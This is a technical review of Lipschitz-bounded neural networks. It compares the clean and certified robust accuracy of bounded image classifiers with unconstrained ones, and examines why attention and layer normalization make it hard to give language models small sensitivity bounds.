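Accurate 1-Lipschitz classifiers exist in theory, but training may not produce them. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network classifies about 93% of the test images correctly, while a leading bounded network trained for certified accuracy on the same 50,000 images reaches 85%. On ImageNet the gap is about 25 percentage points. On CIFAR-10, at least, most of the loss seems to come from training for large margins, and very little from the bound itself.

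### What to compare

The capability lost to a bound is how much less accurate the bounded network is than an unconstrained network of similar size, trained on similar data with similar computing power. Certified robust accuracy needs a separate column because an ordinary network has a clean accuracy (accuracy on unaltered images) but no useful certificate.

Published results rarely match on size, data and compute at once. For example, a LipNeXt with 512 million parameters gets 92.7% on CIFAR-10 when its training set includes artificially generated images. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) reports 93.0% for an unconstrained ResNet-18, which has only about 11 million parameters and was trained without generated images. Because of these differences, the similar scores don't show that the constraint no longer lowers accuracy.

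Certified radii are Euclidean distances, with every colour value scaled between 0 and 1. The most common radius is 36/255, or about 0.14. A change of that size could move one colour value of one pixel by 36 of its 255 steps. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, it moves each by about two-thirds of a step. A radius of 1, spread evenly over a 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet photograph, allows about the same change per value, which is too small for people to see.

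### Small photographs, 2021 to 2026

The table lists results that Hu and colleagues collected for networks trained without generated images. An earlier section describes the layers in the first five models. LiResNet is a residual network that keeps its bound small with a penalty in the loss, and BRONet builds orthogonal layers from reflections. Accuracies are percentages, and "cert." means certified robust accuracy at the stated radius.

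| Year | Model | Parameters | CIFAR-10 clean | Cert. 36/255 | Cert. 108/255 | CIFAR-100 clean | Cert. 36/255 | Cert. 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Cayley | 21M | 74.6 | 61.4 | 32.1 | 43.3 | 29.2 | 11.0 |
| 2021 | SOC | 27M | 76.3 | 62.6 | 36.0 | 47.8 | 34.8 | 15.8 |
| 2022 | CPL | 236M | 78.5 | 64.4 | 33.0 | 47.8 | 33.4 | 12.6 |
| 2022 | AOL | 136M | 71.6 | 64.0 | 49.0 | 43.7 | 33.7 | 20.7 |
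| 2023 | SLL | 236M | 73.3 | 64.8 | 47.1 | 47.8 | 36.7 | 22.2 |
| 2024 | LiResNet | 83M | 81.0 | 69.8 | 42.9 | 53.0 | 40.2 | 19.2 |
| 2025 | BRONet | 68M | 81.6 | 70.6 | 42.5 | 54.3 | 40.2 | 20.3 |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 64M | 81.5 | 71.2 | 45.9 | 53.3 | 41.3 | 21.8 |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0 | 73.2 | 43.3 | 57.4 | 44.1 | 22.2 |

Over five years, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about 10 points and certified accuracy at 36/255 rose by about 12. The AOL network has the lowest clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 but the highest certified accuracy at 108/255, so no single column is enough to rank these models.

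Better layers explain little of the progress. Hu and colleagues also list seven ways of enforcing the bound in networks of 59 to 83 million parameters, all trained with generated images. Certified accuracy at 36/255 on CIFAR-10 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. Cayley layers, which date from 2021, reached 77.7%, compared with 61.4% in the original network, and BRONet's reflections were only 0.6 points better. Most of the improvement must have come from larger networks, better training and more data.

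Prach and Lampert (2024) cite similar evidence in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, from a controlled comparison of 1-Lipschitz layers that they published with Brau and Buttazzo the same year. Methods that needed very different amounts of memory and computing power reached quite similar robust accuracy.

Most small design choices in LipNeXt have little effect on accuracy. Changing its nonlinear function, its treatment of image edges and positions, or the corrections in its optimizer lowered certified accuracy at radius 36/255 on CIFAR-10 by at most 1.1 points. However, removing the shift that passes information between neighbouring pixels lowered clean accuracy from 85.0% to 62.2%.

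### ImageNet and LipNeXt

Earlier bounded networks did poorly on ImageNet, and few had more than 100 million parameters. LipNeXt has one or two billion. Hu and colleagues trained separate models for two radii. They chose 36/255 because it is common for Lipschitz methods and 1 because it is common for randomized smoothing. That rival method classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common label, and its guarantee holds only with high probability.

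| Year | Model | Parameters | Generated images | Trained for 36/255: clean | Cert. 36/255 | Trained for 1: clean | Cert. 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | LiResNet | 51M | No | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| 2024 | LiResNet++ | 83M | Yes | 49.0 | 38.3 | – | – |
| 2025 | BRONet | 86M | No | 49.3 | 37.6 | – | – |
| 2025 | BRONet | 86M | Yes | 52.3 | 40.7 | – | – |
| 2026 | LipNeXt | 1B | No | 55.9 | 40.3 | 40.2 | 21.1 |
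| 2026 | LipNeXt | 2B | No | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

The headline result is a gain of 8 points in certified accuracy at radius 1. It compares a model of two billion parameters with one of 51 million, the only earlier Lipschitz model in the table with a result at that radius. The larger model also had more than twice the clean accuracy. At radius 36/255, Hu and colleagues claim a gain of 3 points, but the largest LipNeXt was only half a point ahead of BRONet trained with generated images. LipNeXt was trained without them, however, and its clean accuracy was almost 5 points higher.

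LipNeXt compares better with BRONet when the models are matched by training time than when they are matched by size. On one machine with eight H100 processors, an epoch took 8.9 minutes for the LipNeXt with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million. BRONet's Fourier transforms need complex numbers, which common training software doesn't support at the lowest precisions, while LipNeXt trains in fast 16-bit arithmetic. When neither model used generated images, LipNeXt led by 6.6 points in clean accuracy and 2.7 points in certified accuracy at 36/255.

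Hu and colleagues write that the gains don't saturate as the model grows. Their evidence is strongest for width. On 400 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, they widened a 32-block network four times, doubling the number of parameters each time. Certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 22.9% to 30.0%, with each doubling adding 1.6 to 2.0 points. Increasing the depth from 32 to 64 blocks added only 0.7 points, and going from 64 to 128 blocks lowered accuracy by 0.1 points.

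Unconstrained networks are far more accurate. ConvNeXt, a 2022 convolutional network whose design influenced LipNeXt, gets about 82% on ImageNet with 29 million parameters, and models pretrained on much larger image collections reach around 90%. The largest LipNeXt gets 57.0% with two billion parameters, about 70 times as many as ConvNeXt. Doubling LipNeXt from one to two billion parameters added 1.1 points of clean accuracy. At that rate, matching ConvNeXt would take about 23 more doublings. One doubling is a poor basis for a forecast, but scale alone doesn't look like a practical way to close the gap.

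### Losses that ask for a margin

Part of the gap comes from the training loss. A prediction is certified at radius ε only if its margin, the top class's lead over the runner-up, exceeds √2·Lε, where L is the network's Lipschitz bound. For a 1-Lipschitz network and a radius of 36/255, the margin must exceed about 0.2. Ordinary cross-entropy doesn't include this threshold, so researchers change the loss.

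The simplest change to the loss is to subtract a fixed offset from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy. The correct class then ranks first in the loss only if its original score leads by more than the offset. Brau and colleagues give √2·Lε as a typical offset.

GloRo, the training method whose code Tobler and colleagues checked, has an extra output that scores √2·Lε more than the runner-up class. Suppose the top two classes score 3.1 and 2.4 and L is 1. At a radius ε of 36/255, the extra output scores 2.6, which is below 3.1, so the prediction is certified. At a radius of 1, it scores 3.8, which is above 3.1, so the prediction isn't certified. Because the extra output is another class, ordinary cross-entropy can train the whole network.

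Two later losses target margins more selectively. EMMA, which LipNeXt uses, adjusts the offset for each image according to the highest-scoring wrong class, so training favors a large margin over that class. BRONet's logit annealing loss gives less weight to images whose margin is already well above the target, so training can concentrate on images that still lack a certificate.

### The bound or the margin?

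Chiron and colleagues trained versions of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with Lipschitz bounds from 1 to 128. They attacked each network with AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, at a radius of 0.5. The table includes an unconstrained network with adversarial training, which trains the network to correctly classify images altered to fool it.

| Network | Clean | Cert. 36/255 | Correct under attack at 0.5 |
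|---|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | 63.1 | 55.9 | 47.5 |
| L = 4 | 78.2 | 62.1 | 51.8 |
| L = 16 | 85.5 | 47.2 | 46.1 |
| L = 32 | 86.7 | 30.8 | 41.9 |
| L = 128 | 88.6 | 0.8 | 32.8 |
| Unconstrained | 93.0 | – | 0.3 |
| Unconstrained, adversarial training | 87.0 | – | 61.9 |

A tighter Lipschitz bound does not by itself limit a classifier's accuracy, because rescaling the scores doesn't change the predictions. Dividing the last bounded network's scores by 128 would give a 1-Lipschitz classifier with 88.6% accuracy. The network trained at L = 1 scored 63.1% because training did not reach that solution.

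The bound changes how sharply the loss responds to a given margin, like the temperature τ in the previous section. At L = 128, a certificate at 36/255 requires a lead of about 26. Cross-entropy is already nearly zero at a lead of 10, so training does little to widen the lead further. At L = 4, the required lead is only 0.8, and cross-entropy still falls as the lead grows beyond that. At L = 1, the loss favors larger margins so strongly that the network misclassifies many images, and even certified accuracy is lower than at L = 4.

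The network at L = 1 was also underconfident. It was right 63% of the time, but it gave its answers an average probability of about 40%. LiST, the training method that Chiron and colleagues propose, adjusts L after every epoch until confidence and accuracy match. On CIFAR-10, L settled at about 35, with 86.6% clean accuracy and 34.5% certified accuracy. Adding an offset to the loss lowered clean accuracy to 76.9% and raised certified accuracy to 63.1%.

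Prach and Lampert separated the two causes more directly by training one 1-Lipschitz architecture with two versions of the same loss. The loss divides the scores by their standard deviation plus a constant t, then subtracts 1 from the correct class's score. With t = 0, the size of the scores cancels out, so tiny margins are as good as large ones. With t = 0.1, small scores stay small after the division, so the network can lower the loss by increasing its margins.

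With t = 0, the network reached 93.2% clean accuracy but 0.0% certified accuracy at 36/255, because its bound was too large relative to its margins to certify anything. With t = 0.1, clean accuracy fell to 76.8% and certified accuracy rose to 61.7%. An ordinary convolutional network in the same study reached about 94% clean accuracy. In this experiment, then, the bounded architecture lowered clean accuracy by about one point, and training for margins large enough to certify predictions lowered it by another 16.

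Nobody has published the same experiment for LipNeXt on ImageNet, but comparing its two versions also suggests that training for a larger radius lowers accuracy. With the same architecture and two billion parameters, the model trained for a radius of 36/255 had 57.0% clean accuracy and the one trained for a radius of 1 had 41.0%. The first model is still 25 points below ConvNeXt, and it is unknown how much of that gap would close if the loss required no margin.

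Some of the accuracy loss comes with any kind of robustness. Adversarial training, which imposes no Lipschitz bound, lowered ResNet-18's clean accuracy by 6 points in Chiron and colleagues' test. The bounded network with L = 32 had almost the same clean accuracy as the adversarially trained one but was 20 points less accurate under attack. However, some of the bounded network's predictions come with a proof of robustness, whereas a stronger attack might still break the adversarially trained network.

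### Fitting the training images is not the main problem

A network trained for large margins could fail because it can't fit its training images or because it doesn't generalize to new ones. Prach and Lampert once leaned towards the first explanation, writing in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023) that fitting the training data generally seemed the bigger challenge for these networks.

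In later experiments, they trained two 1-Lipschitz networks on CIFAR-10 for 3,000 epochs, without random crops and flips, and with an offset of √2, which corresponds to a radius of 1. Both fitted the training images robustly, and the fully connected one had almost perfect certified accuracy on them even at radius 1, seven times the usual radius. Both did much worse on the test images. A convolutional network trained with crops and flips had 93% certified accuracy on the training images at radius 36/255, but only 62% on the test images.

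This shows only that the networks are large enough for 50,000 images, and a far larger dataset might need larger networks. Hu and colleagues' results are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, enlarging LipNeXt beyond a certain size raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy, a sign of overfitting. On the much larger ImageNet, both measures were still improving at the largest model sizes, so network size may limit accuracy there.

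### What more data buys

To measure the effect of data, Prach and Lampert trained on random subsets of CIFAR-10. They doubled the number of epochs each time they halved the number of images, so every network received the same amount of computation. Each doubling of the data added about 5 points of certified accuracy at 36/255. More computation on the same data helped much less, and the gains shrank as computation increased. With enough training, fully connected networks did about as well as convolutional ones, which is unusual for image classification.

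Results on MNIST and CIFAR-100 suggest that the full curve is S-shaped. It is nearly flat when data are scarce, rises steadily with the logarithm of the number of images, and flattens again near 100% accuracy. The gain of 5 points per doubling applies only to the middle of the curve.

Researchers can extend CIFAR-10 with images generated by a diffusion model. Adding about a million such images raised LiResNet's certified accuracy at 36/255 from 69.8% to 78.1%. That is a large gain, but at 5 points per doubling, 21 times as much data would have added about 22 points. Prach and Lampert suggest that the lower quality of generated images may explain part of the shortfall. In their own tests, the gains from adding data without enlarging the network eventually got smaller.

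Training LipNeXt, with 256 million parameters, on additional generated images raised its clean accuracy from 85.0% to 88.2%, its certified accuracy at 36/255 from 73.2% to 79.2%, and its certified accuracy at 108/255 from 43.3% to 54.9%. The gain was greatest at the largest radius. But these images bring in outside knowledge, because they were made for LiResNet and filtered with a model trained on 940 million images. To measure the accuracy lost to the constraint fairly, the unconstrained network should be trained on the same images.

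Brau and colleagues doubt that researchers can scale up data indefinitely. They cite Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 study of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, which used the maximum norm to measure changes to images. The study's best network trained on 300 million generated images and reached 74% robust accuracy, but this accuracy was not certified. Under the study's scaling law, robust accuracy levels off at around 90%, and reaching that level would take about a billion times as much computation.

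### Why robustness needs so many examples

Prach and Lampert constructed a problem that is easy to learn but almost impossible to learn robustly. Each input is a list of d numbers. The first d − 1 are each randomly +1 or −1, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination. The last number is tiny, and its sign indicates the label.

An ordinary classifier can always be right by using the sign of the last number, but a robust classifier can't rely on that number because a tiny change to the input can set it to zero. It has to use the arbitrary rule instead, which it can learn only from the combinations in its training set. For a training set of 50,000 examples, the proof sets d to 23, which gives about four million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them, so no learning method can average more than 51% robust accuracy. A perfect robust classifier still exists,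 since it only needs to store the rule.

CIFAR-10 photographs have the same properties in a less extreme form. Prach and Lampert split the images into 3,072 perpendicular directions, ordered by how much the images vary along them. The directions after the first 512 account for only 2% of the variance. An ordinary network given only those directions still classified 85% of the test images correctly. A 1-Lipschitz network certified just 9% at 36/255, even on the training images, because differences this small can't produce large enough margins.

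The strongest 16 directions hold 72% of the variance, but an ordinary network using only those classified 43% of the test images correctly. When Prach and Lampert combined these 16 directions with the faint remainder, ordinary accuracy was 86% and certified accuracy was 35%. So ordinary networks get some of their accuracy from faint patterns that no robust classifier can rely on, whether or not it has a Lipschitz bound.

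*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) argues that the data limit how high certified accuracy can go. Suppose, for example, that inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1, and the class changes at 0. At a radius of 0.1, even a classifier that is always right can't certify the 10% of inputs that lie within 0.1 of 0. Where classes overlap, the limit is lower still. The paper's estimated limits, which use the maximum norm, were consistently above what the best methods had achieved.

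Prach and Lampert doubt that such a ceiling explains the poor results on photographs. People recognize the objects in photographs accurately even after changes of this size, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust must exist. If they are right, the accuracy that bounded networks now lose isn't an unavoidable result of the bound. But they also estimate that the simplest robust method, which classifies each CIFAR-10 image by its nearest neighbour, would need at least 10³¹ training images to bring those neighbours to a distance of about 1.

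## Can a language model be given a sensitivity bound, and at what cost?

Every layer of a bounded image classifier has a finite Lipschitz constant, so the designer only has to keep the constants small. Language models are harder to bound because standard attention, which combines information from different tokens, has no finite constant. Small models built with substitutes for standard attention work well. But when Newhouse and colleagues trained a model with 145 million parameters and a bound of 10, it predicted the next token correctly only 21% of the time, compared with 39% for an ordinary model. The version that matched the ordinary model's accuracy had a bound of 10²⁶⁴.

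### Why standard attention has no bound

An attention layer multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It scores each pair of tokens by taking the dot product of one token's query with the other's key and dividing by √d, where d is the number of entries in each key. The softmax function then exponentiates a token's scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights that add up to one. The layer's output for that token is the weighted average of all the values.

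Attention outputs an average that stays within the range of the values, but it can still be very sensitive to its input because the weights also depend on the input. A small change in a query can move weight between values that are far apart. Suppose there are three tokens, each a single number: 0, 100 and −100. If the learned matrices all equal 1, the first token's scores are all zero and its output is the plain average, 0. If the first token changes to 0.01, its scores for the other two become 1 and −1, their weights become 67% and 9%, and the output rises to about 57. The layer has multiplied the change by more than 5,000. With the other two tokens at 1,000 and −1,000, that factor can be a hundred times larger.

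*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves this in general. When one token's vector is zero, the layer's Jacobian contains a term proportional to the variance of the other tokens, which can be arbitrarily large. The result holds for the Euclidean norm, the maximum norm and all the norms between them, even when biases are added to the queries and keys.

Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs stay within a known range. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that all existing upper bounds for standard attention rely on such a restriction. But Kim and colleagues warn that a finite constant can still be too large to be useful. According to a theorem cited in *Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (2026), the constant for bounded inputs scales with the square root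 of the number of tokens, so a text of 10,000 tokens contributes a factor of 100 in every attention layer.

### Layer normalization

Transformers also use layer normalization, which subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides the result by their standard deviation. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *LipsFormer* that the Jacobian of this operation grows without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero. For example, layer normalization turns (0.001, −0.001) into (1, −1) and (−0.001, 0.001) into (−1, 1), which puts the two vectors 1,000 times as far apart. With entries a million times smaller, they would end up a billion times as far apart.

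Whether layer normalization is Lipschitz depends on ε, a small constant that most programs add to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. The survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) reports that it isn't Lipschitz, while *Semantic Smoothing* treats it as if it were. Kim and colleagues prove that layer normalization has a bound if ε is positive, and that the bound grows as ε shrinks. In the Euclidean norm, the largest possible stretch is 1/√ε if the layer has no further scaling, or about 316 when ε = 10⁻⁵. A model with 24 such layers would then have a product bound of around 10⁶⁰ from these layers alone.

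This amplification happens only when a token's entries are nearly equal. On the texts tested in *Chaos in reason*, layer normalization shrank perturbations. But a global bound has to cover every possible input, so designers of bounded transformers usually remove or replace layer normalization.

### Attention based on distance

Kim and colleagues replace the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key. In the example above, the first token is at distance 0 from itself and 100 from the others, so the others get almost no weight, and moving the first token to 0.01 changes almost nothing. More generally, a token at distance r from the query token has at most e^(−r²) times the query token's own weight. It therefore contributes a variance of at most about r²e^(−r²), which never exceeds 0.37.

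This argument works only if a token's query is close to its own key, so the layer must use the same matrix for queries and keys. With different matrices, a query could be equally far from all keys, and a small movement could again shift weight between distant values. Many faraway tokens can also together receive substantial weight, so the bound still grows with the number of tokens N, roughly as log N in the maximum norm and √N log N in the Euclidean norm.

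Kim and colleagues measured how much this hurts performance by training models to predict the next character in the Penn Treebank, a collection of English text. The table shows the best test loss at a fixed learning rate, where lower is better. The last column is for models that also divide each attention layer's output by the layer's bound, which makes the layer 1-Lipschitz.

| Layers | Dot product | Distance | Distance, divided by bound |
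|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.061 | 1.168 | 1.246 |
| 6 | 1.021 | 1.023 | 1.103 |
| 10 | 1.025 | 1.019 | 1.072 |
| 14 | failed | 1.018 | 1.039 |
| 18 | failed | 1.034 | 1.031 |

Distance-based attention did about as well as dot-product attention in models with six or more layers, and it trained reliably at depths where dot-product attention failed. Dividing by the bound made shallow models clearly worse, but adding layers recovered most of the lost performance. However, Kim and colleagues constrained only the attention layers, so the models as a whole had no useful bound.

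### LipsFormer

Qi and colleagues tried to make every part of a transformer Lipschitz, mainly to stabilize training. Their network, LipsFormer, differs from a standard transformer in four ways:

- It replaces layer normalization with CenterNorm, which subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation.
- It scales queries, keys and values to length one before computing attention, then multiplies the scores by a number τ.
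- It multiplies each block's output by a small learned weight α before adding it to the block's input.
- It starts training with weight matrices that have a spectral norm of 1.

If a network has M blocks, each with a Lipschitz constant of at most κ, and α is 1/M, the whole network's constant is at most (1 + κ/M)^M. This never exceeds e^κ, however deep the network is. When κ = 1, e^κ is about 2.7.

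But κ can be very large. Scaling a vector to length one has the same problem near zero as layer normalization, so LipsFormer also needs an ε. For a text of 128 tokens with τ = 12, ε = 10⁻⁶ and weight matrices of norm 1, Qi and colleagues' formula gives a bound of about 390 million for a single attention layer. Newhouse and colleagues found that the published code sets ε to zero, which may leave no finite bound.

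LipsFormer also guarantees its bound only at the start of training, because nothing stops the weights and α from growing afterwards. The smallest LipsFormer based on CSwin, an image transformer, reached 83.5% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 82.7% for the corresponding CSwin model. This suggests the replacement parts help training, but it doesn't show that a bounded network can be this accurate.

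### Averaged connections and 1/d scaling

Large, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Optimization in the Modular Norm*, wanted training settings that keep working as a network gets wider or deeper. They assign each part of a network a sensitivity, then multiply the sensitivities of parts that follow one another and add those of parts that run side by side. Two of their design choices make it possible to bound a transformer's sensitivity.

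One is to average a block's output with its input, as Parseval networks do. If there are N residual connections, each computes

((N − 1)/N) x + (1/N) block(x).

If every block is 1-Lipschitz, so is the network. With 24 residual connections, each keeping 23/24 of its input, the original embedding makes up (23/24)²⁴, or 36%, of the final vector.

The other is to divide the dot products by d instead of √d. The usual √d suits random vectors. If the entries of a query and a key are independent and have variance 1, their dot product typically has a size of about √d. But if the two vectors point the same way, their dot product can reach d, and dividing by √d leaves a score of √d. Dividing by d keeps all scores between −1 and 1 if queries and keys have a root-mean-square (RMS) norm of at most 1. The RMS norm is the Euclidean norm divided by the square root of the number of entries.

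Large and colleagues prove that attention is then 1-Lipschitz in its queries, keys and values, if the values also have an RMS norm of at most 1. They measure a change in a text by the largest RMS change in any one token. Because the queries, keys and values all come from the same activations, their sensitivities add up to 3, and the layer divides its output by 3 to compensate.

### How sharply can bounded attention focus?

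Scores between −1 and 1 make it hard for attention to single out a token. Suppose one token among 1,000 has a score of 1 and all others have −1. Its weight is

e¹ / (e¹ + 999e⁻¹) ≈ 0.7%,

compared with 0.1% if all scores were equal. Even with only two tokens, the preferred one gets at most 88%. To give one token among 1,000 a weight of 90%, its score must be ln(9 × 999), or about 9.1, higher than the others.

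If a token has 0.7% of the attention weight, replacing it with one whose value differs by 1 changes the output by only about 0.007, as long as the weights stay the same. Later layers would have to amplify this difference, which 1-Lipschitz layers can't do. A model could instead pass information along in several steps, with each layer attending only to a few nearby tokens, but this takes more layers.

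Multiplying the scores by about 4.6 would allow a gap of 9.1, but it would also raise the attention layer's bound from 1 to about 4.6. With averaged connections, that increase might be acceptable. If 12 of a model's 24 blocks had a bound of 4.6, the rest had a bound of 1 and all activations stayed within norm 1, the stack's bound would be at most (1 + 3.6/24)¹², or about 5. Sharp attention therefore doesn't by itself explain the extremely large bounds of the larger models below.

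### Choosing a weight constraint and an optimizer

To keep the bound throughout training, Newhouse and colleagues also had to constrain the weight matrices. They compared seven methods on small fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10 with Muon, the optimizer whose updates have a known maximum norm. The third column shows whether each method came within one percentage point of the accuracy of the baseline, weight decay.

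| Constraint | Effect on singular values | Within 1 point | Keeps a preset limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Shrinks all by the same fraction | Baseline | Yes |
| Spectral weight decay | Shrinks only the largest | No | No |
| Spectral normalization | Divides all by the largest | Yes | Yes |
| Stiefel projection | Pushes all towards one value | No | Yes |
| Spectral hammer | Resets only the largest to the limit | No | No |
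| Spectral soft cap | Lowers large ones, roughly | Yes | Yes |
| Spectral hard cap | Lowers large ones, more precisely | Yes | Yes |

The three methods that came within a point let the smaller singular values differ from the largest. The Stiefel projection, which makes a matrix nearly orthogonal, did worse. This fits Miyato and colleagues' objection to making all singular values equal.

Newhouse and colleagues also compared Muon with AdamW by training about 1,600 CIFAR-10 networks and 800 small transformers. With weight decay and spectral normalization, Muon reached a lower loss at a lower Lipschitz bound than AdamW did. They suggest that the limit on Muon's updates may be the reason. With AdamW, the only competitive method was the spectral hammer, which doesn't guarantee a bound.

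The choice of optimizer and constraint can make a large difference to the bound at the same accuracy. Two CIFAR-10 networks both classified about 45% of images correctly, but the one trained with Muon and the soft cap had a bound of 15.2, while the one trained with AdamW and weight decay had a bound of about 7,600. The first was also more accurate under attack. Because the networks differ in both optimizer and constraint, we can't tell how much each contributed, and 45% is far below the accuracy of good CIFAR-10 networks.

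### A small model with a small bound

Newhouse and colleagues' first language models predict the next character in a collection of Shakespeare's works about a million characters long. The models use averaged connections and 1/d scaling, but no layer normalization. A three-block model with a sensitivity bound below 2 reached a validation loss of 1.29 and predicted 60% of characters correctly, while a published six-block baseline with no bound had a loss of 1.47. The best constrained model reached a loss of 1.20 with a bound of about 6.

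These results show that a language model can have a small bound and still work, but not that the bound improves the model, because Newhouse and colleagues used a different optimizer and searched over many settings, while the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. Newhouse and colleagues also had to halve the learning rate at each successive connection back from the output, and they say they don't know why.

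### Scaling to 145 million parameters

Newhouse and colleagues trained their larger models on internet text, starting from the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a model of roughly GPT-2's size to a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible. They removed layer normalization and other stabilizing measures, replaced the residual connections and attention, and capped the norms of all weight matrices. These norms are spectral norms rescaled to match the RMS norm, so a matrix with norm 1 never increases a vector's RMS norm.

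| Model | Cap on weight norms | Lipschitz bound | Tokens | Accuracy (%) | Loss | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speedrun baseline | None | None | 0.7B | 39.4 | 3.280 | 148,480 |
| Modula baseline | None | None | 0.7B | 37.4 | 3.491 | 1,464 |
| LipsFormer | None | 10¹³⁰ | 0.7B | 30.1 | 4.130 | 61 |
| Normalization | 1 | 10 | 0.7B | 21.2 | 5.047 | 14 |
| Hard cap | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.7B | 34.8 | 3.810 | 71 |
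| Soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7B | 36.5 | 3.567 | 292 |
| Normalization | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7B | 36.2 | 3.582 | 103 |
| Normalization | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8B | 39.5 | 3.280 | 160 |

With a bound of 10, the model's accuracy fell by 18 percentage points. Its loss of 5.05 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about 156 equally likely tokens, compared with about 27 for the baseline. With a cap of 8, the soft-cap model came within 3 points of the speedrun baseline and within 1 point of an unconstrained model built with Large and colleagues' Modula software package. To match the speedrun baseline, Newhouse and colleagues had to raise the cap to 16 and train on four times as many tokens.

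The modified model had no layer normalization, but it trained stably with weight caps and diverged without them. Newhouse and colleagues also removed several of the speedrun's optimizations, which may explain part of the accuracy gap.

The figures for LipsFormer come from Newhouse and colleagues' own version, which they trained with Muon to give it a fair chance. The bound they report may be too low, because they set N in Qi and colleagues' formula to 128, the size of an attention head, but N is the number of tokens. For a text longer than 128 tokens, the formula gives a larger bound.

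### Where do 264 orders of magnitude come from?

Newhouse and colleagues' algorithm first finds a limit on the size of the activations at every layer, then uses these limits to bound the network's sensitivity. A rough version of the calculation for the last model assumes that every weight matrix has a norm of exactly 16. The model alternates 12 attention blocks with 12 feed-forward blocks, and each block's output has a weight of 1/24 in the average.

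1. The embeddings start with an RMS norm of at most 1.
2. An attention block passes its input through two matrices and divides by 3, so it can enlarge the activations by up to 16 × 16/3, or about 85. After averaging with the block's input, the factor is about 4.5.
3. A feed-forward block also has two matrices. Its nonlinear function contributes a factor of 1/1.13, so the block can enlarge the activations by up to 227, or about 10.4 after averaging.
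4. Each pair of blocks can therefore enlarge the activations about 47-fold. After 12 pairs, the limit is about 10²⁰.
5. Attention's sensitivity depends on the size of the values multiplied by the size of the queries or keys. Both grow with the activations, so the sensitivity grows with the square of the activation limit.

In the first attention block, where the limit is 1, the sensitivity after averaging is at most about 2,700. This bound grows by a factor of 47² with each later block, reaching about 6 million in the second. By the twelfth, it is 47²², or about 10³⁷, times the first block's bound.

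Multiplying everything together gives a rough bound of about 10²⁷⁴. Newhouse and colleagues' figure is somewhat lower because they used the norms of the individual trained matrices. Of the 274 orders of magnitude in the rough bound, 12 come from the feed-forward blocks, 41 from the weights in the attention blocks, and 221 from the activation limits. Furuya and colleagues' transformer depends on the same kind of limit.

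With a cap of 1, neither kind of block can enlarge the activations, so the bound doesn't grow from block to block. The bound of 10 comes mostly from the last step, where the model multiplies its scores by 8. The code's quick estimate of the norms also let the weights exceed their cap by about 10%.

The published runs include no caps between 1 and 8, so they don't show how accuracy changes in that range. By the same rough calculation, a cap of 2 would give a bound of about 10⁷ before the final scores. That would still be too large for a useful guarantee, but much closer to one than 10¹⁰⁵.

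### How loose is the bound?

The activation limits are clearly too high. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the model with a bound of 10²⁶⁴ was 160, while the rough calculation puts the limit on the RMS norm at 10²⁰. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the model operates far from the worst case. The baseline's largest activation was 148,480, almost a thousand times that of the bounded model.

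But small activations don't prove low sensitivity. The function sin(1000x) never leaves the range from −1 to 1, but its slope reaches 1,000. The baseline's large activations don't prove high sensitivity either, because its normalization layers rescale them. Measuring the norm of the Jacobian on real text, as Farid did for Pythia, would give better evidence. In Pythia, the actual stretch was far smaller than the product of the layers' stretches.

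A tighter activation limit would not be enough on its own. Even with proof that no activation exceeds 160, the rough calculation would give a bound of about 10¹⁰⁶. With proof that the RMS norm is at most 1 everywhere, the bound would be 10⁵³. Better constants for individual operations would help even less. For example, halving the bound on softmax's sensitivity in all 12 attention blocks would reduce the total by a factor of at most 4,096. A much tighter bound would require either smaller weights or a calculation that accounts for how the layers work together, as the methods for small networks do.

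### What would the bound guarantee about text?

Even a bound of 10 guarantees little for the 145-million-parameter model, because it limits the RMS change in the scores for all possible next tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. If only one score changes, an RMS change of 1 allows that score to change by √50,000, or about 224. Suppose the top token leads by 5. By the certificate formula, it is sure to stay on top only if no embedding changes by more than

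5 / (√2 × 10 × 224) ≈ 0.0016

in RMS norm. Two perpendicular embeddings of norm 1 are 1.41 apart, so the guarantee covers about a thousandth of the distance between unrelated tokens.

The Shakespeare model does much better because it predicts from only 65 characters and has a bound of 2. With the same lead of 5, it could tolerate changes of up to about 0.22 in every embedding at once. That guarantee could be useful against noise or rounding errors in the embeddings, but it wouldn't cover replacing one character with an unrelated one.

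Making the bound smaller wouldn't solve this problem, because the distance between two texts is the largest change in any one token. Replacing one token with an unrelated one counts as a change of about 1.41, and so does replacing every token. If the bound guaranteed that no single replacement could affect the output, it would therefore also guarantee that replacing the whole text couldn't. The Euclidean norm distinguishes one replacement from many, but it counts inserting a word at the beginning as a large change, because every later word moves to a new position.

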